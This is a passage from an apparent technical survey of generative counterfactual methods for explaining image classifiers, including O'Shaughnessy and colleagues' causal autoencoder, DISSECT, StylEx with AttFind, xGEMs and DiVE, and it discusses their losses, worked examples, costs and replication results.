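In the data, the features are independent and a quarter of the points belong to class 1. The generator can balance the classes more evenly by turning its two factor directions toward each other, so that both point toward the corner where both features are positive. If the directions have unit length and lie symmetrically around the diagonal at an angle φ to each other, the generated features have a correlation of cos φ, and the share of class 1 is 1/2 − φ/360°. The last column of the table measures the loss of fidelity as the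 Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the generated inputs.

| Angle φ between the factors | Correlation of the features | Share of class 1 | I(α; Y) in nats | Loss of fidelity in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 25% | 0.562 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 33% | 0.637 | 0.19 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 42% | 0.679 | 2.31 |
| 0° | 1 | 50% | 0.693 | infinite |

Maximising the influence minus λ times the loss gives an angle of about 36 degrees for λ = 0.01, 51 degrees for λ = 0.05 and 81 degrees for λ = 1. In simulations with a nearly sharp classifier, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that the two directions moved apart as λ grew. They also simulated three other versions of the influence measure. Only the average of the factors' individual scores did not favour parallel directions.

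Parallel factors would make the explanation misleading. Every generated point would have two equal features, so no sweep could produce a point that meets one condition but not the other, and the classifier would seem to depend on a single aspect.

The example also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the generator reproduces the data, the influence cannot exceed the entropy of the classifier's average class probabilities over the real dataset, which is 0.562 nats here. A researcher can compute this entropy and compare it with the influence reached in training. A higher influence means that the generator has changed the mix of classes.

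### Choosing K, L and λ

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose to treat the choice of settings as a constrained problem, in which influence should be as high as possible without letting fidelity fall below an acceptable level. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start without causal factors and train for fidelity alone, adding noncausal factors until fidelity stops improving. This determines the total number of factors and the level of fidelity to aim for.
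2. Convert one noncausal factor into a causal one. Then increase λ until fidelity returns to about the level of step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the influence stops rising, and use the settings from just before it levelled off.

λ needs adjusting after every conversion because the conversion changes the relative weights of the two terms. The resulting number can look deceptively small. For the 3s and 8s the procedure selected λ = 0.05, but the fidelity term adds up contributions from 784 pixels, while the influence cannot exceed 0.693 nats. A weight of 0.05 does not mean that fidelity counts for a twentieth as much as influence.

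The procedure leaves "stops improving" and "about the level" to the user's judgement. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found the procedure vague and missing from the original code. They wrote their own version, in which a value had levelled off when the next iteration reversed its trend. Fidelity was close enough when it was within 5 per cent of the target, or closer to the target than the next iteration's fidelity. λ started at 0.001 and was multiplied by about 3.2 each time.

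For the classifier of 3s and 8s, this version selected one causal factor, nine noncausal factors and λ = 0.001, compared with the original settings of one, seven and 0.05. Verhoeven and colleagues saw no significant difference between the resulting explanations. This is reassuring for users who pick slightly different settings, at least on an easy task. But two careful readings of the same procedure produced values of λ that differ by a factor of 50, so anyone reporting such an explanation should state how they applied the stopping rules.

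A single causal factor can combine several properties of the data, so K = 1 does not mean that the classifier uses only one. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ended up with one causal factor for a two-class problem and two for each of their three-class problems, always one fewer than the number of classes. Class probabilities sum to one, so for two classes a single number describes the output completely, and a single factor may be able to control it. In the linear example, the vector a can give weight to many features, yet one factor along a captures their combined effect. Similarly, if a classifier recognises an 8 partly by its loops and partly by a scanner artefact, the same factor could include both.

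### Digits and clothing

The first image experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 3s from 8s, and it reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on test images. They then trained the autoencoder with K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05. Varying α turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's prediction. Varying each of the seven noncausal factors changed stylistic features such as slant and thickness, but not the prediction.

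A second experiment added a class, so the classifier distinguished 1s, 4s and 9s. The generative model used two causal and two noncausal factors, with λ = 0.1. Fine steps along the first causal factor show the left branch of a 4 gradually closing into the loop of a 9 while the stem stays in place. A coarse sweep would have shown a 4 followed by a 9, but not which strokes changed when the classifier's output switched.

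O'Shaughnessy and colleagues set these sweeps beside maps from four saliency methods (LIME, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and L2X). One reviewer objected that this was not really a comparison, because a map and a series of images are different kinds of explanation. Another expected sample images to be of little use in complex problems where nobody already knows which properties separate the classes. The digit experiments cannot resolve this second objection, because people already know that loops distinguish an 8 from a 3 and so recognise them in the sweep. A test with users would be needed to find out whether they would recognise an unfamiliar property.

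The quantitative results come from Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. The classifier separated T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and the procedure selected K = 2, L = 4 and λ = 0.05. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first measured the information flow from each of the six factors to the output. The flow was large for the two causal factors and small for the four noncausal ones.

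They then tested how the classifier's accuracy changes when one factor carries no information about the image. They encoded each validation image, replaced the value of one factor with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result, and classified it. For comparison, they classified images encoded and decoded without any replacement, because the detail lost by the autoencoder can itself lower accuracy. Randomising either causal factor lowered accuracy considerably, while randomising a noncausal factor made almost no difference. Verhoeven and colleagues reproduced these results and found the same outcome when they extended both measurements to the two digit classifiers.

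A reviewer noticed that the second causal factor had higher information flow, but randomising the first reduced accuracy more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not address this in their reply. The two measurements can disagree because information flow depends on the class probabilities, whereas accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. Consider a two-class classifier and a factor that takes two equally likely values. If the factor moves the probability of class 1 between 0.55 and 0.95, its information flow is 0.119 nats, but the predicted class never changes. If it moves the probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the flow is only 0.005 nats, but the predicted class changes whenever the factor does.

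There are other possible reasons why the two measures rank the two causal factors differently. The flow calculation draws all factors from the prior, while the accuracy test keeps the other factors at the values of a real image, and these may be distributed differently. The accuracy test also compares the prediction with the true label, so a change from one wrong answer to another does not affect it. The published results do not show which reason applies. Both measures clearly distinguish the causal factors from the noncausal ones. The division into two causal factors is partly arbitrary, because rotating them into each other leaves their joint influence unchanged.

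### The capacity certificate

A generator that is too small cannot represent both the data and the classifier's behaviour. To help users judge whether their generator is large enough, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the influence term to derive a guarantee about how often someone who knows only α would be wrong about the classifier's output.

The best guess for a given α is the class with the highest probability p(y | α), and its average error is

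π = E[1 − max_y p(y | α)].

On Fashion MNIST, the influence reached 1.03 nats. With three classes, H(Y) is at most log 3 = 1.099 nats, so the uncertainty that remains once α is known is

H(Y | α) = H(Y) − I(α; Y) ≤ 1.099 − 1.03 = 0.069 nats = 0.099 bits.

A result by Feder and Merhav from 1994 converts this uncertainty into a limit on the error. When the best guess has an error probability e, the entropy of the output is at least 2e bits. For example, a fair coin has an error probability of one half and an entropy of one bit. Since this holds for every value of α, it also holds on average, and therefore

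π ≤ 0.099 / 2 ≈ 0.05.

In the worst case, the classifier's output would be certain for about 90 per cent of the values of α and a coin toss between two classes for the other 10 per cent. Guessing would then be wrong for half of that 10 per cent, or about 5 per cent of all values, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95 per cent of the classifier's behaviour.

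That conclusion holds only for generated inputs, because the calculation uses codes drawn from the prior and images made by the decoder, and no real photographs. The certificate is therefore meaningful only if the generator also has good fidelity. Suppose, for example, that a generator can produce only three patterns, one for each class, that the classifier assigns each to its class with probability 1, and that α selects among them. The influence is then log 3 and the guaranteed error is zero, even if none of the patterns looks like clothing.

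O'Shaughnessy and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they varied the size of the generator from 8 to 64 filters per convolutional layer, or about 12,000 to 324,000 parameters in total. With 8 filters, the generator could not achieve both good influence and good fidelity. Its factors still roughly separated what affected the classifier's output from what didn't, but the generated clothes looked little like the training images. With 64 filters, the separation was clear and the images looked realistic.

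Fidelity does not rule out every distortion either. Patterns too faint for people to notice can change some classifiers' outputs. A decoder could add such a pattern whenever α changes, which would increase α's influence on the output while barely affecting the reconstruction. The published digit sweeps show visible changes of shape, so faint patterns are not the only changes in them, but the certificate would not distinguish visible changes from faint ones.

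The figure of 5 per cent also depends on estimating the influence from small samples, and such estimates tend to be too high. If the true influence were 1.01 nats instead of 1.03, the limit on the error would rise from about 5 to 6.4 per cent. Even an error of 5 per cent matters for this classifier, which misclassifies 4.8 per cent of real test images. An explanation could meet the guarantee and still miss as many cases as the classifier gets wrong, and an auditor often wants to understand the classifier's mistakes.

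The certificate assumes an ideal guesser who knows p(y | α) exactly. A person who has seen only a few sweeps may predict the classifier's output much less accurately.

### Scale, cost and training data

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues doubted that the method would work on larger problems. One asked what would happen if a classifier relied on many factors, rather than one to three, or if the data distribution was hard to learn. The other pointed to large photograph collections such as ImageNet, where the generator might need as much capacity as the classifier it is supposed to explain. If the classifier is a black box, the researcher may not know that capacity. The meta-reviewer, who summarised the reviews, leaned toward acceptance but asked for a discussion of complex classifiers with many relevant factors.

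O'Shaughnessy and colleagues responded by adding the capacity certificate and the experiment on generator size, and acknowledged that the amount of computation required was a concern. These additions help a user decide whether a generator is large enough for a given classifier, but they don't answer the reviewers' question about scale, because the new experiment used the same small network to classify three types of clothing.

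Verhoeven and colleagues measured the cost when they repeated the experiments on the same type of graphics card.

| Task | Classifier | Autoencoder without influence term | Autoencoder with influence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1 min 11 s | 5 min 24 s | 34 min 25 s |
| Digits 1, 4 and 9 | 2 min 47 s | 5 min 17 s | 25 min 4 s |
| Three clothing classes | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 58 s | 23 min 40 s |

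The influence term made training 4.7 to 6.4 times as long, and explaining a classifier took 8 to 29 times as long as training it. Almost all of this time goes into generating and classifying 2,500 extra images at each training step. Half an hour is manageable, but each image would take longer with a larger generator and classifier, and the search for K, L and λ repeats the whole training several times.

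Verhoeven and colleagues accepted the paper's main claims but judged that the method, as implemented, would probably work only for small datasets and simple classifiers. Their attempt to extend it to a text classifier failed, although they could not tell whether the method or the difficulty of generating text was responsible. Their evidence on scale is also limited because they did not test a larger image classifier. They showed that the computation required grows quickly, but not that the factors would stop separating. Other researchers have since developed versions of the method for graphs.

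Another reviewer worried about access to training data, which companies often keep confidential. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replied that the generator can learn from any relevant dataset, but the reviewer remained puzzled. The reply is correct, so outside auditors can use the method, but the choice of dataset limits what they can find. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on a mark that only one hospital's machines leave on the image. If an auditor's images all come from other hospitals, the generator will never produce the mark, and none of its factors could reveal the dependence, however high the influence and fidelity were.

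Verhoeven and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the computation. One is to estimate the influence from fewer new images, for example by reusing some from earlier training steps. The other is to fine-tune an already trained generator with the influence term, which would avoid learning the data distribution from scratch for every classifier. They had tried the second approach with their text generator, and the influence stopped improving within three passes through the data.

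## Explaining photograph classifiers with adversarial generators

A variational autoencoder like the one O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained on digits and clothing tends to blur photographs, because averaging over possible images lowers its reconstruction error. Suppose a black hair (pixel value 0) crosses a white background (pixel value 1) in one of two neighbouring pixels, and the code does not specify which. A decoder that draws the hair in one of them is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 2 for each mistake, so its expected error is 1. Making both pixels grey (0.5) always gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so training favours a grey smear that no photograph contains. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator would learn to recognise such smears as generated, so the generator has to place the hair in one pixel.

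Blur is a small defect in a 28-by-28-pixel digit, but in a photograph it can remove details that the classifier responds to, such as a spot on a leaf. No sweep can then reveal that the classifier depends on those details. This is the main reason researchers turned to adversarial generators to explain photograph classifiers.

### One path across the decision boundary

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN to change a photograph step by step until a two-class classifier's prediction flips. They added an encoder E so that the generator can start from a real photograph x, and divided the classifier's probability range into equal bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1. The generator receives the code E(x) and a target bin, and produces a version of x that the classifier should place in that bin. Requesting each bin in turn gives a series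 of images, for example from a serious face to a broad smile.

Training enforces three requirements. The images have to look real, so a discriminator compares them with photographs from the same bin. The classifier's probability for each image has to match the requested one, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises any difference. This penalty uses the classifier's gradient as well as its output. The edits also have to be reversible: given a photograph or an edited version of it, with the photograph's original probability as the target, the generator has to return the original photograph.

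Singla and colleagues compared their GAN's images with those from xGEM, an earlier method based on a variational autoencoder. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the features of generated images lie from those of real ones. For a smile classifier, the distance was 106.3 with xGEM and 35.8 with the GAN. For a chest X-ray classifier, it was 326.3 with xGEM and 58.1 with the GAN. Because of the blur in xGEM's images, a face recognition network matched none of its edited faces to the original person. The network matched 85 per cent of the GAN's faces when the edit changed the smile and 72 per cent when it changed the apparent age.

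The X-ray classifier detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers outlined the heart in the generated images and found that its average size increased with the requested probability, as the definition of the disease implies. Other anatomy also changed, and the generator had difficulty preserving fine details such as the shape of the collar bones. Only 28 per cent of the edited X-rays had codes closer to their own original than to any other edited X-ray, compared with 88 per cent of the faces with edited smiles. A doctor who looked at one series could not be sure which changes had moved the classifier's output.

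A single path has this problem even when the images are perfect, because everything that raises the probability can change at once. To test whether a series would reveal a bias, Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on faces in which everyone who smiled was male. They used a separate gender classifier to compare the edited faces with the originals. When the edit removed a smile, the predicted gender changed in 35 per cent of faces, compared with 8 per cent for a smile classifier trained on balanced data. When the edit added a smile, it changed in 12 per cent of faces for the biased classifier and 7 per cent for the balanced one.

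Singla and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. For the biased classifier, the majority chose "smile and gender" in only 12.5 per cent of the series. A viewer who noticed the change in gender could not tell whether the classifier used gender or the generator had changed it for another reason. The discriminator compares each edited face with real faces from the same bin, so it rewards the generator for reproducing whatever is common there, including features that the classifier ignores. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a GAN trained on biased data reflects the bias.

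### DISSECT: several paths, five losses

Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, extended this design to several paths, which they call concept traversals. If a smile classifier responds to blond hair and to a fringe, one path should change the hair colour and another should add the fringe. The user chooses the number of paths, K. The generator receives the photograph's code, the number k of the concept to change, and a target probability t:

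x′ = G(E(x), c(t, k)).

The grid c(t, k) is all zeros except for a single 1, whose row encodes t and whose column encodes k. The face experiment used 11 levels of t and two concepts, so the grid had 22 entries. Ghandeharioun and colleagues rounded t to fixed levels because conditional GANs usually handle discrete inputs better than continuous ones. The researchers trained the system with five losses.

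The classifier alignment loss compares the classifier's probability for the edited image, f(x′), with the target:

L_f = −[ t log f(x′) + (1 − t) log(1 − f(x′)) ].

The published formula lacks the leading minus sign, which it needs because training minimises the loss. For t = 0.9, the loss is 0.693 if the classifier outputs 0.5, 0.325 if it outputs 0.9, and 0.470 if it outputs 0.99. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so the generator learns to change the classifier's output gradually and not just to flip its decision. The minimum of 0.325 is the entropy of the target. Subtracting it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Singla and colleagues used, so for a given target the two losses train the generator in the same way.

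The reconstruction loss covers the case in which nothing should change. If t equals the photograph's current probability, f(x), the generator has to return the photograph, whichever concept it receives:

L_rec = (1/K) Σ_k ‖x − G(E(x), c(f(x), k))‖₁.

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Without this loss, every generated image might differ from the original in lighting or background, and a viewer could mistake these differences for part of the explanation.

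Cycle consistency extends the idea to edited images. The generator takes x′, receives the same concept k with the original probability as the target, and produces x″ = G(E(x′), c(f(x), k)). The loss is the difference between x″ and the original, averaged over concepts and targets:

L_cyc = (1/K) Σ_k E_t ‖x − x″‖₁.

A generator could satisfy the alignment loss by replacing a serious woman with an unrelated smiling one. It could not then restore the first woman from the second, so the cycle loss would be large. But a low cycle loss requires only that x′ contain enough information to rebuild x. A network can store some of that information in patterns too faint to see, so a low cycle loss does not prove that the edit left everything else visibly unchanged.

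The adversarial loss keeps the images realistic. The discriminator D assigns a score to each image, and training pushes its scores above 1 for real photographs and below −1 for generated ones:

L_D = E[max(0, 1 − D(x))] + E[max(0, 1 + D(x′))].

The generator minimises −E[D(x′)], so it is trained to raise the discriminator's scores for its own images. An image already beyond its threshold adds nothing to L_D, so the discriminator learns mainly from images it cannot yet separate clearly.

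These four losses do not prevent all K concepts from changing the same thing. A fifth one addresses this with another network, R, which sees an image before and after an edit and predicts which concept changed. If R_k is the probability that it assigns to the correct concept, the loss is

L_r = −log R_k(x, x′) − log R_k(x′, x″).

The first term of the loss covers the edit and the second covers its reversal. The generator and R both minimise this loss, whereas the generator and the discriminator have opposing objectives. If there are two concepts and both turn hair blond, the best R can do is assign each concept a probability of one half, and each loss term stays at 0.693. If one concept changes the hair colour and the other adds a fringe, R can identify them and the loss can approach zero.

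For K equally likely concepts, log K minus the average of this loss's first term is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the two images and the concept that changed. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead maximise the information that a factor gives about the classifier's output. In DISSECT, the alignment loss makes the concepts influential, and the information term only makes them distinguishable.

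The generator minimises a weighted sum of five losses. In the face experiment, the weights were 1 for the adversarial and alignment losses, 100 for reconstruction and cycle consistency, and 2 for concept prediction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the last weight by inspecting images and training curves. They also measured its effect by training a new network afterward to recognise the concepts. With a weight of zero, this network was correct half the time, no better than chance. With a weight of 2, it was correct 98 per cent of the time. At 10, the concepts remained easy to distinguish, but the images no longer looked real and the classifier's output hardly followed the target.

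### Distinguishable concepts can still overlap

R can tell two concepts apart even if each changes several aspects of a photograph. For example, one concept could add lipstick and blond hair, and the other lipstick and a fringe. R would identify both without error, but neither concept would show whether lipstick affects the classifier's output.

A test on images of coloured three-dimensional shapes gave a similar result. The classifier accepted an image if the object was red or the floor was cyan. Starting from rejected images, DISSECT found one concept for each colour. Starting from an image with both a red object and a cyan floor, it produced two concepts that each changed both colours. One gave a dark orange object on a lime floor, and the other a violet object on a magenta floor. This was unavoidable, because the classifier rejects such an image only if both colours change, but the two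 concepts were still versions of the same joint change rather than separate aspects. In an experiment on synthetic skin lesions, one of the five concepts combined surgical markings with colour. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee meaningful concepts and may miss some of a classifier's biases.

The choice of K makes this harder to detect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues set K to 2 for the shapes and the faces, where they had built two dependences into the classifier or its training data. An auditor would not know the number of dependences in advance. If the classifier uses only one aspect and K is 2, the alignment loss still pushes both concepts to reach every target, while the fifth loss pushes them to differ. The generator may then split one dependence into two variants, such as light blond and dark blond. DISSECT also has no counterpart to the noncausal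 factors β, so it cannot show a user what the classifier ignores.

### StylEx: a generator that receives the classifier's output

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator with thousands of adjustable coordinates and then searched for the ones that influence the classifier, instead of training a fixed number of concepts. Their method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN known for generating realistic faces.

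StyleGAN2 converts an intermediate code w into a separate style vector for each layer of the generator, and each number in a style vector strengthens or weakens one of that layer's features. StyleSpace is the space of all these numbers. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had found that single StyleSpace coordinates often control one visible attribute, although nothing in the training requires this. Lang and colleagues relied on this tendency but expected an ordinary StyleGAN2 to miss attributes that matter to a particular classifier. For example, a generator trained on retinal scans could produce convincing scans but never include the small lesions that indicate disease.

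They brought the classifier into training in two places. First, the generator receives the classifier's output C(x) alongside the code w = E(x) from the encoder. The style vectors are then

s = A · [w, C(x)] + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b are learned. Each coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of the code and the classifier's output, plus a constant, which encourages StyleSpace to include attributes related to the output.

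Second, the training loss includes a classifier term. The full loss is

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

L_adv is the adversarial loss, and L_reg is a smoothness penalty that StyleGAN2 already uses. L_rec compares the photograph x with its reconstruction x′ pixel by pixel, by perceptual similarity, and by their encodings. The classifier term, L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the original.

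For example, a lesion that covers 20 pixels of a 256-by-256 scan takes up 0.03 per cent of the image, so smoothing it away barely changes the pixel error. But if smoothing it away lowers the classifier's probability of disease from 0.9 to 0.2, L_cls rises from 0 to 1.36 nats. Training to reduce L_cls therefore strongly pushes the generator to draw the lesion.

L_cls trains the generator to preserve the classifier's output, whereas DISSECT's alignment loss trains it to change that output. No term in the StylEx loss rewards a counterfactual or makes a single coordinate influential.

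### How AttFind ranks coordinates

The search procedure, AttFind, looks for coordinates that move images toward a chosen class y. It starts with a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes and repeats four steps:

1. For every image, move each unselected coordinate by a fixed amount, first up and then down. Generate the edited image and record how much the classifier's score for y changes.
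2. Average the changes over all images. Discard a coordinate if moving it in either direction raises the average score.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images for which this change exceeded a threshold, because the selected coordinate already explains them.

The search stops when it has found the desired number of coordinates or has no images left. The score is the logit, the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. If the other class's logit stays the same, an increase of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.07. A coordinate can therefore rank high without coming close to changing any decision.

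Because of step 4, AttFind's list can differ from a ranking by average effect. Suppose AttFind starts with 100 cat pictures and a threshold of 1. Coordinate A raises the dog score by 3 in 60 of them, coordinate B raises it by 2.5 in the same 60, and coordinate C raises it by 2 in the other 40. The average effects are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.8. AttFind selects A and removes those 60 pictures. B has no effect on the remaining 40, so AttFind selects C and stops. The list is short and varied, but it omits B even though the classifier responds to B in most of the pictures. An attribute missing from the list may therefore still influence the classifier.

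Step 2 can also discard a coordinate that matters to the classifier. With the earlier classifier that flags handwriting with a strong slant in either direction, AttFind would discard the slant coordinate, because a large enough change in slant either way raises the score of most unflagged samples. Lang and colleagues note that their averages can be read as estimates of the average causal effect. Unlike information flow, this measure can miss such patterns.

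People still have to name the coordinates that AttFind finds. In the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, the first attribute for a classifier of cats and dogs is an open mouth, followed by dropped or pointed ears. An open mouth does not distinguish the species, but it may have influenced the classifier because dogs in photographs often pant.

### How often ten attributes flip the decision

Lang and colleagues changed up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 random images and counted how many images changed class. They compared three versions. The first used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and chose coordinates with Wu's method, which selects those whose values differ between labelled groups. The second combined an ordinary StyleGAN2 with AttFind. The third was the full StylEx, which includes the classifier in training.

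| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, Wu's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement for faces comes from the search method, AttFind. An ordinary generator already draws beards, glasses and white hair, so AttFind only has to locate them. Wu's method performs poorly because it measures how an attribute correlates with a label, not how changing the attribute affects the classifier. Training the generator with the classifier makes a large difference for leaves, wild cats and retinas. The retinal generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so AttFind had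 no signs of disease to find.

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images. Changing 40 flipped it on 94 per cent. A user who looked only at the top ten would therefore have an incomplete explanation of this classifier, even though each attribute might be easy to understand.

A perturbation too small to see can change many classifiers' decisions, so a high flip rate alone does not show that an explanation is good. Lang and colleagues therefore ran a user study, in which people could recognise most of the attributes and tell them apart.

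### Rebuilding the missing training code

Lang and colleagues released one trained model, for perceived age, and a notebook that runs AttFind. They did not release their training code, which depended on internal Google software. Two groups of researchers rebuilt it independently.

Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, first rebuilt the network and loaded the published weights into it. AttFind then found the same top four attributes for perceived age: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. This confirms that the search works as described, but it is weak evidence that the training does, because both versions used the same weights. The researchers also noticed that the classifier's probability for one face was 17 per cent in the original paper but 39 per cent in both the original notebook and their own version.

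Training from scratch was much harder. Van de Geijn and colleagues used handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 by 32 pixels, and each run of 50,000 steps took about nine hours on one graphics processor. The reconstruction error often stayed high for a long time before suddenly dropping, and in some runs it never dropped. Their successful example used a classifier that always output "8", so the generator had effectively trained without a classifier. They therefore could not test the central claim about training, that including the classifier produces more relevant attributes. They concluded that the original results were probably replicable but that success might depend on chance.

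A second group, van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), got further. In a report with the same title, they trained their own models on three datasets at reduced resolution, repeated the flip test and ran a study with 54 users. They found that the attributes were distinct, sufficient to flip decisions, and recognisable "to a certain degree". They caution that their lower resolution and poorer image quality prevent a direct comparison with the original results.

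The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real photographs, increased with the number of attributes changed in a counterfactual. In the flip rates, a class change after one edit is therefore stronger evidence than one after ten, since the classifier may be responding partly to the unnatural look of the ten-edit image. The same concern applies to the 40 attributes for cats and dogs.

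### Comparison with the variational method

Lang and colleagues consider the method by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues the closest in spirit to their own, but write that it works only on small images. Neither they nor Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested it on their photographs.

The DISSECT experiments included several variational autoencoders with an added classifier term, and these performed badly. However, the term measured only the slope of the classifier's output along each coordinate at the encoded point. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas the mutual information that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues maximise covers the whole range of a factor. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried many versions of their term, but the output rarely rose steadily along any coordinate, and coordinates that should have had no influence on it gained some. These failures show that the slope is a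 poor training signal, but not how a larger autoencoder trained with mutual information would perform.

| | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | DISSECT | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What encourages distinct factors | Independent prior, plus an influence term that concentrates the effect in α | A network that predicts which concept changed | The natural tendency of StyleSpace, plus the removal of explained images in AttFind |
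| Where influence comes from | Training, through mutual information | Training, through target probabilities | A search after training |
| Access to the classifier | Probabilities and gradient | Probabilities and gradient | Outputs and gradient for training, outputs alone for the search |
| Reported cost | 24 to 34 minutes per classifier on one graphics processor, for small images | About 1,000 processor-hours for all models, including the baselines | About a week on eight processors |
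| Are the factors independent? | Yes, when drawn from the prior | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Lang and colleagues' method, StylEx, needs a new generator for each classifier, and a week of training on eight processors comes to 1,344 processor-hours. For this reason, van de Geijn and colleagues considered StylEx applicable in many domains but impractical. The search adds to the computing time, and they needed about a minute to find the attributes of a single image at 32 by 32 pixels.

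Because StylEx separates training from searching, a researcher can also train it without the classifier, so the classifier's gradient isn't needed. This lowered the flip rate by less than one percentage point for the two face classifiers in the flip test, so an auditor who can only query a face classifier can still use the method with little loss. For retinal scans, leaving the classifier out of training would have made the method useless.

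The lack of independence affects the two adversarial methods differently. DISSECT applies one concept at a time, so its concepts have no joint distribution and a user cannot tell how they would interact. In StylEx, all coordinates depend on the same code and the same classifier output, so they are correlated across photographs. AttFind is still a valid intervention on the generator, because it sets one coordinate and holds the others fixed. But mutual information computed from the coordinates of real photographs may not equal information flow. Changing several coordinates together can also produce combinations that never occur in the data, which may be one reason realism fell in the second replication.

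None of the three methods guarantees that each factor controls one aspect.

### After 2022

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs as the generators in this field. They avoid the instability of training a generator against a discriminator, and researchers can often start from a large pretrained model, as in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024). Van de Geijn and colleagues point out that AttFind, the search method in StylEx, should work with autoencoders in general, since it only needs coordinates to change and a classifier to query.

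## Using a generator that is already trained

StylEx requires training a new generator for each classifier, which takes a lot of computation. An auditor with twenty classifiers can avoid most of that computation by training one generator on the data, or downloading one, and keeping its weights fixed. The auditor then explains each classifier by searching the generator's latent space for changes that affect the classifier's output. Because the latent codes are the same for every classifier, the auditor can also test all the classifiers on the same edits.

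### Searching for one counterfactual at a time

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, trained an encoder and a generator once, then ran a separate search for each image. For an image x and a target class y, the search looks for the code z that minimises

L(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y),

where G is the generator and f the classifier. The first term grows as the generated image moves away from x, and the second is large while the classifier's output is far from y. Starting from the code of x, the search follows the gradient in small steps until the classifier's label switches.

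The search can get stuck. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, tried this kind of search on a classifier of handwritten digits, and only 83 per cent of the resulting images received the target label. They attribute the failures to gradients that shrink almost to zero before the search reaches the target label. ABELE, the method in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020), uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It produces many codes near that of the original image, discards those that a discriminator rejects as unrealistic, and queries the classifier on the rest. It then fits a simple model that imitates the classifier's decisions in that neighbourhood.

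Searching for the nearest counterfactual of a smiling face usually just removes the smile, which tells the auditor of a smile classifier nothing new. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such results trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, and designed DiVE to find others. Their generator is a variational autoencoder with a penalty on total correlation, which encourages independent coordinates. For each image, DiVE optimises several changes to the code at once. Its loss rewards changes that move the classifier's output to the target, keep the image similar and alter few coordinates. It also penalises changes that point in similar directions.

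Different directions can still produce different kinds of smile. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each coordinate z_j influences the output, using the Fisher information. If p is the probability of class 1, this is the average over the data of

(∂p/∂z_j)² / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero for a coordinate that the classifier ignores. They then group the coordinates that act together on the output and confine each explanation to one group. If one group contains everything to do with smiling, the other explanations have to change something else.

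One test of DiVE used a classifier of young and old faces. An explanation counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but a second network, trained on other face data, still assigned the face to its original age group. DiVE's explanations were non-trivial in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for an improved version of the search by Joshi and colleagues. Giving that search DiVE's autoencoder raised its share to 35 per cent, so about half of the improvement came from better-separated coordinates. These percentages measure how often a method finds an apparent mistake by the classifier, and the second network can also be wrong.

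DiVE also underestimated a known bias. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated Singla and colleagues' experiment in which everyone who smiled in the training data was male. DiVE's edits changed the apparent gender in 22 per cent of faces when they added a smile and 36 per cent when they removed one. The figures should have been 75 and 67 per cent, by the researchers' own estimate of the classifier's bias.

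### One direction for a whole dataset

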